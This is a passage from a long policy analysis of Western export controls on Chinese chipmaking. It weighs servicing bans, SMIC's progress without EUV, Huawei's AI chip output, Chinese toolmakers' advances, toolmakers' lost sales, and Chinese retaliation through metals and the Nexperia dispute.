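The withdrawal of American support in October 2022 is the closest thing to a trial of a servicing ban. According to McGuire, SMIC South, China's most advanced fab, with the country's largest 7-nanometre production line, lost all its American support but kept running, added capacity and raised its yields (the share of chips that work).

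SMIC began shipping chips from its second 7-nanometre process in 2023, the year after the Americans left, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole*. Yields were rumoured to be poor, particularly for large chips, and SemiAnalysis thought such fabs could not survive without subsidies.

American companies dominate inspection and much of etching and deposition, so SMIC South's continued operation is good evidence that an advanced fab can run for more than a year without its suppliers' engineers in those steps. It is much weaker evidence about lithography, because ASML stayed. McGuire credits machines and maintenance from allied countries with helping SMIC South to keep operating and expand. A joint withdrawal would remove that help too, and no Chinese fab has yet had to manage without it.

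Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, nearly went out of business after the United States put it on the Entity List in 2018. Supporters of a ban can cite this case, but the listing also restricted the company's purchases of new American machines, so the case does not show what losing servicing would do to a fab that already has its equipment.

### What a withdrawal might give away

@lithos_graphein opposes the ban for a different reason, arguing that a withdrawal would hand the West's lead in lithography to China. If ASML gave up its service contracts, the Chinese toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna could service the 350 immersion machines and copy them part by part. It would also gain access to the machines' operating data, which even the fabs cannot see and which ASML uses to improve its designs. The engineer believes a Chinese company could use these data to build the banned machines itself.

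The engineer also thinks Washington will benefit as time passes. As long as Chinese fabs have working ASML machines, they have little reason to risk production on a new supplier's. The engineer considers Nikon's immersion machines as good as ASML's, yet even Nikon cannot get them into advanced fabs. Meanwhile, the chips China can make with its present machines will become obsolete.

This argument depends on the uncertain assumption that ASML's presence now prevents copying. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help* (2025) repeats a story from *The National Interest*, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese engineers damaged a machine while trying to copy it and had to ask ASML for technical support. If the story is true, ASML's service did not stop them from taking the machine apart, though the accident suggests they still had much to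 learn.

Copying a part also requires the ability to make it. McGuire notes that a flaw the size of a bacterium in a DUV machine's lens would destroy the image. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times say ASML's immersion machines are exceptionally complex to reverse-engineer.

The operating data might help more, but only if the machines kept running after ASML left and Aishengna could read data that the fabs cannot. If the machines failed within a year, as some supporters of a ban expect, there would be little new data to collect, though Chinese engineers could still take the idle machines apart.

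The claim that ASML's machines keep Chinese rivals out is weaker in a state-directed industry than in an ordinary market. State-owned companies provided 69 per cent of the five largest toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, according to the Select Committee, and Beijing can press them to accept an inferior domestic machine. SMIC is reportedly already testing one. Because the engineer is anonymous, readers also cannot judge whether a commercial interest is involved.

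The Select Committee wants to restrict allied servicing of advanced Chinese fabs, but it suggests that BIS could license servicing needed to protect the integrity of a controlled machine, such as some lithography machines. Such licences might keep Chinese toolmakers away from ASML's technology, but they would also keep the machines whose loss would hurt China most running.

### Parts for Chinese-built machines

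Chinese toolmakers depend on foreign suppliers too. McGuire lists the main subsystems of an advanced machine:

- vacuum pumps;
- radio-frequency generators, which power the plasma in an etching machine;
- units that deliver gases and chemicals;
- multilayer optics;
- precision stages, which position the wafer.

McGuire judges that China's toolmakers will remain extremely reliant on American and allied components for years. Optics are a particular weakness. The Select Committee found that Chinese companies, lacking lenses and mirrors as good as Zeiss's, had turned to novel but less efficient designs. Yet Ball told Congress that American and allied companies may legally sell China even some of the parts used in EUV machines.

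The United States has put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, which cuts them off from American parts. The allies' rules on parts are narrower, so a Chinese toolmaker can replace many American components with Dutch, German or Japanese ones.

Khan argued that China would find it much harder to replace all the machines at once, and the Select Committee applies the same argument to parts in its case for wider controls. A ban on components would hinder Chinese companies each time they tried to copy another foreign machine.

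Members of the House made a similar request in a letter to the administration in early 2026, which SemiWiki quotes. They wanted allies to impose country-wide controls on all equipment and subcomponents that China cannot produce itself. If the allies missed a deadline, the United States could forbid them to use American components in chokepoint machines bound for China. The threat is serious because, according to McGuire, ASML and Tokyo Electron both need parts that only American companies make.

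Components are harder to control than machines because they are smaller, more numerous and less distinctive. A pump can serve a permitted production line, a banned one or a factory outside the chip industry. Officials also lack a settled list of the parts that matter. The Select Committee proposes that BIS ask toolmakers to identify them, in confidence if necessary, and revise the list every year.

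A ban would also give Chinese component makers customers who now buy abroad. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued similarly in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has sales to lose, but his argument may still be correct.

The Select Committee replies that China may already be giving its toolmakers as much money as they can absorb. That addresses subsidies but not customers. Makers of pumps and lenses probably need customers' orders and feedback as much as toolmakers do.

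The case for a ban is strongest for parts that China is furthest from making, such as high-grade optics, because Chinese suppliers that cannot yet provide them would gain little from the loss of foreign competition. The House members' test, whether China can produce the part itself, also favors banning these parts, but the answer will change as Chinese suppliers improve. In October 2024 the Committee's two leaders warned the Dutch and Japanese governments that joint controls would lose their effect if each update took a year or more. A list of components would probably need updating more often than the current lists of machines.

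## What the controls have changed in China

Chinese fabs bought far more foreign machines after October 2022 than before. They have also made denser chips without EUV, and in 2026 a Chinese company began producing immersion machines. Yet Huawei's output of AI chips still provides only a few per cent as much computing power as the output of Nvidia, the American market leader. Supporters and critics of the controls can both cite facts like these, because the effect of the policy depends on what China would have done without it.

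### What Chinese fabs bought

The fullest purchase figures come from the five largest toolmakers, all of which cooperated when the House Select Committee on the CCP collected their sales data over 11 months. The data cover the companies' 2022 to 2024 financial years and the first months of 2025. The Committee assumed the numbers were accurate and let each company comment on the findings about it.

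The five companies earned $38 billion from chip plants in China in 2024, which was 39 per cent of their worldwide revenue and 66 per cent more than in 2022. These percentages imply that they earned about $23 billion there in 2022, or a quarter of their total. Their revenue from the rest of the world fell from roughly $69 billion to $60 billion over the same two years, so all their growth came from China. The $38 billion probably includes some sales to Korean-owned and Taiwanese-owned plants in China, but state-owned Chinese companies accounted for more than two-thirds of it.

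Much of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue came from companies that the US government regards as a threat. Companies on a US restricted list by 2025 accounted for 45 per cent of the combined Chinese revenue of four of the five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. SMIC and YMTC were among the thirty largest Chinese customers of all five. The Committee found that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers sold substantially more to restricted companies as US rules tightened. It also suspects that Lam Research moved some sales from restricted companies to newer ones that the United States had not yet listed.

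CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, written by Gregory Allen with data up to 2024, argues that the controls changed what China bought more than how much. Chinese fabs bought fewer advanced machines than they otherwise would have, and more machines for older chips. They also bought early, in case the rules tightened again, so rising purchases do not show that the controls failed. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had ordered, and many machines were probably still waiting for installation.

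Purchases may have eased since then. The Committee's data up to March and April 2025 show a slight fall in Dutch and Japanese sales to restricted companies. In the first half of 2026, China accounted for about 16 per cent of ASML's net sales, according to a Reuters report on the first Chinese-built immersion machines (The Straits Times, 2026). China's share could have fallen because customers elsewhere bought more, so it does not prove that Chinese fabs spent less.

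### What SMIC can make without EUV

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is N+3. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) used an electron microscope to examine cross-sections of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip made with N+3. For comparison, they did the same with a cheap phone chip made with TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process that uses some EUV.

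| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113 million | 108 million |
| Spacing of the finest wires | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Likely patterning of those wires | Quadruple | Double |

SMIC has therefore slightly exceeded the density of N6, which uses EUV, but it needs more passes. N6 is also several generations old. TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's newest generation of AI chips, fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, about twice as many as N+3. The research institute Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead until at least 2030.

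In 2020 Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's N5 process, until American rules cut it off. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could match N5's density, so Huawei's newest phone chips are still less dense than those it could order from TSMC in 2020. The ban on TSMC's deliveries caused the initial setback, and the equipment controls have made it harder for SMIC to close the gap.

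SMIC also looks better on density than on performance. In one standard test, Apple's low-power processor core did 20 per cent more work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core did on 4.5 watts, or more than five times as much work per watt. Some of the difference comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

A teardown cannot reveal yields, because only working chips are sold. Reliable figures for SMIC are hard to find. SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year* reposts a press report that gives an expected yield of around 30 per cent at 5 nanometres, but this was a forecast from unnamed industry sources before production began.

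Huawei's AI chips, sold under the name Ascend, give an indirect clue. The Ascend 910C of 2025 contains two logic dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. For the Ascend 950 of 2026, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei reduced each die to about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. If defects fall on a wafer at random, the share of dies without any defect shrinks exponentially with their area:

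share of good dies = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

The defect rates below are assumptions, since SMIC does not publish its own.

| Defects per cm² | Good dies at 665 mm² | Good dies at 400 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 14% |

Huawei gave up 40 per cent of the logic area in each chip. It would have gained little from this if defects were rare, so the decision suggests that SMIC still loses many large dies to defects.

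### How many wafers and AI chips

Estimates of SMIC's volume differ by a factor of two or more. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarises a February Nikkei report that put China's whole output of 7nm and 5nm chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called these figures conservative. Capacity normally exceeds output, but such a large gap suggests either that SMIC's lines run well below capacity or that one estimate is wrong.

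Other Chinese chipmakers are joining SMIC in making advanced chips. According to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong expects to make several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026. Nikkei's sources said China wanted to make 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years.

China may already own enough lithography machines to print the extra 80,000 wafers a month. By the earlier calculation, one of ASML's newest immersion machines can print 176 finished wafers a day, so about 15 running without a break would be enough. SMIC's process needs more exposures than that calculation assumed, and machines stop for repairs, so the number needed is probably several times higher. That would still be a modest share of the roughly 350 immersion machines in China, though not all of those are accurate enough and most are already used for other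 production.

Epoch AI modelled each source of memory available to Huawei and estimated that the company would produce 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei also expected to ship 1.5 million.

| Ascend version | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, ordinary DRAM, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
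| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Because each Ascend is also much weaker than Nvidia's current chips, Huawei's total output has less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's. The upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6 per cent. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, the share could remain at around 1 per cent until 2028.

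Estimates for 2025 differ much more. The US government thought Huawei was making no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in China that year, while Epoch AI estimates a total of 800,000. Part of the gap may exist because the figures count different things. Many of the 2025 chips contained logic from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so the larger number reflects Huawei's stockpiling and smuggling as well as what Chinese fabs can make.

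Analysts also disagree about what limits production now. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) points to SMIC's shortage of advanced capacity, whereas Epoch AI points to memory. A rough calculation suggests that memory is the tighter limit for Huawei. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table need 2.14 million good logic dies. If about 140 dies fit on a wafer and 30 per cent of them work, Huawei needs a little over 4,000 wafers a month, about a fifth of Nikkei's low estimate. But SMIC's lines also make phone chips and serve other AI chip designers, who may find logic capacity just as scarce.

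The memory shortage makes it harder to tell how much the machine controls have achieved. The United States banned exports of high-bandwidth memory itself in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei's output will depend more on how fast CXMT can expand, and CXMT still buys foreign machines.

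### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

Chinese toolmakers supplied 14 per cent of the machines bought in China in 2023, up from 6 per cent in 2020, according to the Select Committee. Allen's CSIS paper gives 9.6 per cent for 2023 and cites an estimate of 15 per cent from the research firm Bernstein. Allen found that Chinese machines were used almost exclusively to make older chips, where they had become more competitive.

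Chinese toolmakers' market share varies widely by type of machine. By CSET's count, they had 11 per cent of world sales in dry etching and 7 per cent in deposition in 2024. If they sold almost everything at home, and China bought about two-fifths of the world's machines, they supplied roughly a quarter of the dry etchers and a sixth of the deposition machines that Chinese fabs bought. In lithography their share was close to zero.

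China's government set targets for the industry in 2015, which Allen lists. Progress has been slower than it planned.

| Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all equipment for 90 to 32 nm made in China | 2020 | Chinese share of all machine purchases was 6% in 2020 |
| 30% of equipment for 20 to 14 nm made in China | 2025 | Chinese machines still almost confined to older chips in 2023 |
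| Chinese immersion DUV machines | 2025 | Production began in 2026 |
| Chinese EUV machines | 2030 | Prototype only |

The immersion machines come from Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital. The Straits Times reports that it took in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a lithography company linked to Huawei. Aishengna planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers.

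ASML expected to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Supplier delays make the Chinese machines slower to build. They still contain some critical Japanese parts and perform less well than ASML's. A fab may need months to prove that one works reliably on a production line. JP Morgan analysts quoted by The Straits Times said the test was yield, accuracy, speed and reliability "over thousands of wafer runs".

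The news still came sooner than some forecasters had expected. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not produce immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Five machines are not commercial scale, so the forecast could still be right, but 20 machines in 2027 would make it look too cautious.

SMEE now says that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its lithography machines are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). This is the company's own count, and a machine with 90 per cent Chinese components can still be unable to run without a foreign lens or laser.

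### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced EUV light but had not made any working chips. Beijing wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The prototype had still made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

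The main public news since then is a prototype light source with an output of 15 watts, which the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented in October 2026. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, describes power and long-term stability as its main engineering problems and puts mass production three to five years away. Power matters because the resist needs a certain amount of light before it reacts. With a weak source, each wafer takes longer to expose, and the machine prints fewer wafers an hour.

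Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, suggested that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results.

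A light source is only one part of a lithography machine, and ASML took many years to get from producing light to reliable production. China may need less time, because it knows that the design works and has hired people who helped build ASML's machine.

### Did the controls speed up self-reliance?

Two CSIS papers differ on how the controls have affected Chinese toolmakers. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that American controls have driven Chinese fabs to replace American machines with Chinese, Dutch and Japanese ones. CSIS produced it with money from Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers that stand to gain from looser rules. Allen argues in the other paper, which the research organisation RAND funded, that China wanted to replace foreign machines anyway and that recent controls have made this harder.

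Allen traces China's aim of self-sufficiency in chips to a 2006 government plan. State funding began well before the broad controls, and the toolmaker NAURA received $1.3 billion in 2021. Allen also found that research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast after 2015, both before and after the United States imposed controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

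Allen's preferred explanation has two stages. The American measures of 2018 to 2020 alarmed Beijing and Chinese companies but left Chinese toolmakers free to buy American parts and advice. The controls of 2022 and 2023 took that help away when the toolmakers already had about as much money and motivation as they could use. Allen calls this explanation plausible but not proven. The spending data also omit SMEE and the toolmakers linked to Huawei, which do not publish such figures. These companies lead China's work on lithography, where the controls are strictest, so the data could miss an acceleration there.

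One of Allen's examples also supports the opposing argument. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology from its production because they feared future controls, although no significant American control yet applied to the company. The years before 2022 therefore do not show how Chinese fabs would have behaved without American pressure.

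Allen replies that wanting to replace foreign machines does not mean China can. China came to dominate solar panels and the machines that make them without any American export controls. Foreign companies can also strengthen their future rivals by trading with them. Until October 2022, American toolmakers could help plan advanced Chinese fabs and solve their production problems, and some did research for Chinese customers.

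To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare fabs under American restrictions with similar unrestricted fabs, before and after each listing. If the restricted fabs switched to Chinese etching machines faster than the others, the controls probably caused the difference. To measure the effect on the machines' quality, researchers would also need to compare Chinese machines that relied on American parts before 2022 with those that did not. If losing those parts held Chinese toolmakers back, the machines that relied on them should have improved more slowly.

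Both comparisons would be imperfect. Unrestricted fabs may buy Chinese machines because they expect to be listed next, which would make the effect of the controls look smaller than it is. BIS restricts the machines that are hardest to make and the most advanced fabs, where Chinese toolmakers would have struggled even without the controls.

Stockpiling distorts the figures further. Suppose Chinese fabs need 100 machines a year and normally buy 80 abroad and 20 at home. If they fear a ban one year and buy the next year's foreign machines early, they import 160 machines that year and none the next, even though their needs haven't changed.

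| | Foreign machines | Chinese machines | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of stockpiling | 160 | 20 | 11% |
| Following year | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Both years together | 160 | 40 | 20% |

The Chinese share seems to fall sharply and then rise sharply, although Chinese toolmakers sold the same number of machines each year. Real fabs do not stop buying abroad entirely, but the same distortion probably makes China's domestic share look too low in 2023 and 2024 and too high afterwards. ASML's smaller share of sales in China in 2026 could mean that fabs are using up their stocks, that Dutch controls are working or that Chinese machines are winning orders. Only the last explanation would be evidence of greater self-reliance, and five immersion machines are too few to explain much of the change.

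Evidence from 2026 strengthens the case that controls make Chinese fabs more willing to buy Chinese machines. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine in September 2025, although it was less capable than ASML's. SMIC would have had less reason to do so if it could have counted on future deliveries and servicing from ASML. Aishengna was also founded shortly after the Netherlands announced its immersion controls, although China had been aiming to build such machines since 2015.

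It is less clear that the controls have helped the machines improve faster. China missed its 2025 deadline for immersion lithography, and supplier problems have limited production since. This fits Allen's view that parts and experience matter more than motivation, but the deadline may simply have been unrealistic.

*SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites industry observers who call the replacement of foreign chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with more than 90 per cent from Chinese customers. But SMIC attributed the unexpectedly strong demand to products such as power-management, controller and specialty memory chips, so the results provide little evidence of whether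 it is catching up with TSMC.

Allen agrees that no change in American policy would persuade China to give up its goal. If so, relaxing the controls would not restore American toolmakers' long-term position, and tightening them would add little to China's determination. The main remaining question is how much more difficult and expensive the controls make the goal to reach. For advanced chips, their effect still shows in SMIC's extra patterning steps and in the density of its chips, which is half that of TSMC's.

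The controls on individual fabs may be losing some of their effect. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two latest 7-nanometre processes to Hua Hong on the government's orders. Chinese fabs can now learn from SMIC what they once had to work out themselves, so BIS ends up restricting each new producer after it has acquired the knowledge.

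## Lost sales and Chinese retaliation

American toolmakers have repeatedly forecast larger losses in China than they later reported, and orders for AI chip factories elsewhere have more than offset their actual losses. Chinese retaliation has mostly hit other businesses, including carmakers.

### What the toolmakers still earn in China

| Toolmaker | Period | Revenue from China | Share of revenue | Own estimate of sales lost to new controls |
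|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Quarter to July 2026 | $2.51 billion | 28% | $600 million in fiscal 2026 |
| Lam Research | Quarter to March 2026 | $2.00 billion | 34% | About $600 million in 2026 |
| KLA | Quarter to September 2025 | About $1.25 billion | 39% | $300–350 million up to the end of 2026 |
| ASML | Forecast for 2026 | About €9 billion | About 20% | – |

The figures for Applied come from Applied Materials (2026). Lam's share is the Chinese revenue in opencapital.sh's *China — Revenue*, a data page, divided by the total revenue in Lam Research (2026). KLA's share and estimate come from *Story Stocks* (2025), a market digest. Zhang reported ASML's share. Tokyo Electron earned roughly two-fifths of its revenue in China in the financial year to March 2025.

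The three American companies made their estimates in autumn 2025, just after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. According to the news site Parameter, new restrictions held up $110 million of Applied's shipments until Washington temporarily reversed the restrictions after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule that November, so much of the forecast loss probably never happened. Lam had expected China to fall below 30 per cent of its sales in 2026, according to Alpha Spread's *Lam Research Corp*. In the March quarter China still provided about 34 per cent, and Lam's revenue there was 36 per cent higher than a year before.

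In October 2022 Lam told investors that the first controls would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023. Its quarterly revenue from China fell by almost half, from $1.53 billion just before the rules to $0.83 billion in mid-2023, but then doubled within three months. For all of 2023, its revenue from China was about $4.8 billion, only $0.7 billion less than in 2022, and a worldwide slump in memory chips accounts for some of that drop. Lam's revenue might have been higher without the controls, but fabs making older chips bought enough to replace most of the business it lost at advanced ones.

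CSIS found the same pattern across the industry. The combined Chinese revenue of Applied, Lam and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. Part of this growth came from stockpiling, so some of the lost sales will come later.

### What AI demand has made up

Between the quarters ending in July 2025 and July 2026, Applied's revenue from China fell slightly, from $2.55 billion to $2.51 billion, while its revenue from the rest of the world rose by 39 per cent, from $4.75 billion to $6.61 billion. Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026) reports that total revenue in the following quarter was 53 per cent higher than a year earlier, and attributes the rise to AI. Even if Applied had lost the full $600 million, that would have been less than 2 per cent of its $34.4 billion revenue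 for the financial year. Lam Research reported that its total revenue also rose, to $6.72 billion in the June quarter.

ASML is the best test, because its Chinese business has shrunk as a share of sales. In the third quarter of 2025, China accounted for 42 per cent. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors that this was part of "a very high cycle" and that 2026 would be more normal, according to the Taipei Times (2025). ASML (2025) predicted that its Chinese sales would fall significantly but its total sales would not. It now expects total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for 2026, about 36 per cent more than in 2025, as the Chinese financial site 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026) reports. The increase of nearly €12 billion is larger than ASML's expected sales in China this year.

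ASML also cannot build machines fast enough to meet demand. ASML (2026) planned to raise its output of immersion machines by 30 per cent in 2027. By October it thought even that was too little, and customers expected shortages until at least 2028. A toolmaker in this position loses little when a government blocks a sale, provided another customer wants a similar machine. It loses more when demand falls and some of the capacity it added during the boom sits idle. Chinese orders would be worth most then, but a Chinese supplier might already have taken them.

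AI demand does less to offset lost Chinese sales for suppliers that sell mainly to makers of older chips, because they can't count on new orders from Taiwan or South Korea. Violating the controls can also be expensive. In February 2026, BIS fined Applied about $252 million for sending ion implanters to SMIC through South Korea without licences.

### Does lost revenue starve research?

Toolmakers have argued since 2022 that export controls slow the industry of the country imposing them, because sales of current machines fund the development of new ones. The argument is sound in principle, since research is a fixed cost and a larger market spreads it over more machines.

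The sums are small so far. Applied spent 12.7 per cent of its revenue on research, development and engineering in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. If it cut research in proportion to lost sales, a loss of $600 million in sales would cut research spending by about $76 million a year. Instead, Applied raised the budget by $402 million in those nine months, to $3.06 billion, and research took a slightly larger share of revenue than a year before. The company also paid its shareholders $2.3 billion in dividends and share repurchases, so it was not short of money for research.

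This does not show what the budget would have been without controls. Companies choose research projects partly by what they expect to earn from them, and permanently losing the Chinese market would make some projects unprofitable even if there was enough cash to fund them. Projects on machines for older chips are the most likely to suffer, since China is the main place where new fabs for those chips are being built.

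*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, found that American suppliers lost market value when their Chinese customers came under export controls. Around the announcements, the suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to those of similar companies whose customers were not affected, a total loss of $130 billion. Bank lending to them, their profitability and their employment also declined. They tended to drop other Chinese customers as well, including some that the controls did not cover, and the paper found no sign that they replaced these customers with buyers at home or in friendly countries.

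The study's comparison group makes it better evidence than a toolmaker's forecast. But it covers suppliers in many industries, and few of them had a source of demand like the AI boom to make up for lost sales. Share prices also reflect what investors feared on the day, and for the large toolmakers those fears have since looked exaggerated.

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China first responded directly on 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government announced its immersion order, by saying that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August. Manufacturers use these metals in radar, fast electronics, infrared lenses and optical fibre. China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium and more than half of its refined germanium. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS issued its third package, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United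 States. In November 2025 it suspended the ban for a year.

Gallium and germanium prices outside China rose steeply, raising costs more for makers of specialised electronics and optics than for toolmakers. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete cut-off of both metals would lower American output by about $3.4 billion, a small amount for an economy of that size. The licences did not change allied policy. Japan and the Netherlands went ahead with their controls and later widened them.

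Rare earths gave China far more leverage. These metals go into the strong magnets in electric motors, and few countries outside China can refine them. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven of them to any country. Within weeks, some European makers of car parts had to stop production lines. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, an article for the think tank CEPA, describes European companies as caught in the crossfire between China and the United States.

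That October China copied the American method of controlling foreign goods. It claimed authority over products made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. It also said it would review case by case orders connected with making chips at 14 nanometres or below, or with the machines that make them. The rules were likely to affect ASML because critical components of its machines need Chinese rare earths, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by TrendForce.

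This time the American government gave way. In the truce of November 2025, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its October rules. American tariffs were part of the same deal, so China's rare earth controls may not fully explain the American concession. Still, it is the clearest case of Chinese pressure winning relief from a control that affected chipmaking machines.

### Pressure on individual companies

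In May 2023 China's internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker, saying they posed a security risk. Micron warned that it could lose a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. Samsung and SK Hynix were the obvious beneficiaries, and American officials reportedly asked Seoul to keep them from taking Micron's place. Washington was therefore worried about backfilling in response to China's restrictions as well as its own. The ban did not soften American policy, and BIS tightened its controls five months later.

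Beijing has also punished companies for what they publish. In October 2025 it put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list and forbade Chinese organisations to share information with it. TechInsights is a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, and it had examined several of Huawei's. The restrictions hurt the firm and may make it harder for outsiders to measure Chinese progress.

China has relied on warnings with Japan. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe retaliation if Tokyo restricted the sale and servicing of more machines. Toyota privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to critical minerals. Japan added a few items to its export control list that month, but it did not adopt the wider limits on servicing that Washington wanted. The threat may have contributed to that refusal, but the evidence is weak because Japan's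 toolmakers opposed such limits for their own reasons.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a company in Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use by the hundreds in each vehicle. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019, and BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. The Affiliates Rule would have extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia.

On 30 September 2025, the day after BIS issued that rule, the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law, to take power over Nexperia's main decisions. The minister cited serious failings in how the company was run and a risk that it would move technology and production out of Europe. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that the company would almost certainly need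 a new chief executive to escape the restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

Beijing responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 per cent of its chips to China for packaging, so the ban cut off finished chips designed and fabricated in Europe. Honda reduced output in North America, and Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages. In a dispute over payment and control, Nexperia's Dutch management then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, which split the company in two.

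China began granting exemptions in November, after the truce with Washington. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order. The court's measures remained in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation into the company's management.

Chinese pressure helped to undo an emergency order within two months, and the harm fell largely on carmakers and their workers. The pressure did not loosen the rules on chipmaking machines, and the EU had added the newer immersion machines to its common control list four days before the minister backed down. Dutch ministers nevertheless learned from the dispute how much damage Beijing could do with parts that cost a few cents.

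### Orders to buy Chinese machines

Foreign equipment makers also lose sales because of Chinese industrial policy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were requiring chipmakers seeking approval to build new capacity to prove that at least half the equipment would be Chinese. The government had not published the requirement, and officials relaxed it for advanced production lines where no Chinese machine was good enough.

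A rule like this takes away sales that export controls still permit. It threatens etching, deposition and cleaning machines first, because Chinese toolmakers are strongest there, so Applied, Lam and the Japanese companies have more to lose than ASML. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography companies had made no significant progress, lacked motivation and posed no competitive threat, according to 财新网's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). His view is consistent with Dassen's warning that a wider ban would speed up Chinese development, since a ban would give those companies the motivation he says they lack. But Aishengna has started to build immersion machines, which fits less well with his view.

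The purchasing rule has had no visible effect on allied controls. Toolmakers can blame the controls for provoking the rule, but if China plans to replace foreign suppliers anyway, a government that does not impose controls is protecting sales its companies will lose later.

### One large toolmaker in a small country

ASML's expected Chinese sales of about €9 billion equal roughly 0.75 per cent of Dutch national output. The same share of American output would exceed $200 billion a year, several times what all the large toolmakers together earn in China. The comparison overstates the Dutch stake, because much of the price of an ASML machine goes to foreign suppliers such as Zeiss. Even so, no single company matters as much to the American government as ASML does to the Dutch one. In 2024 the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven after ASML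 had hinted that it might expand elsewhere.

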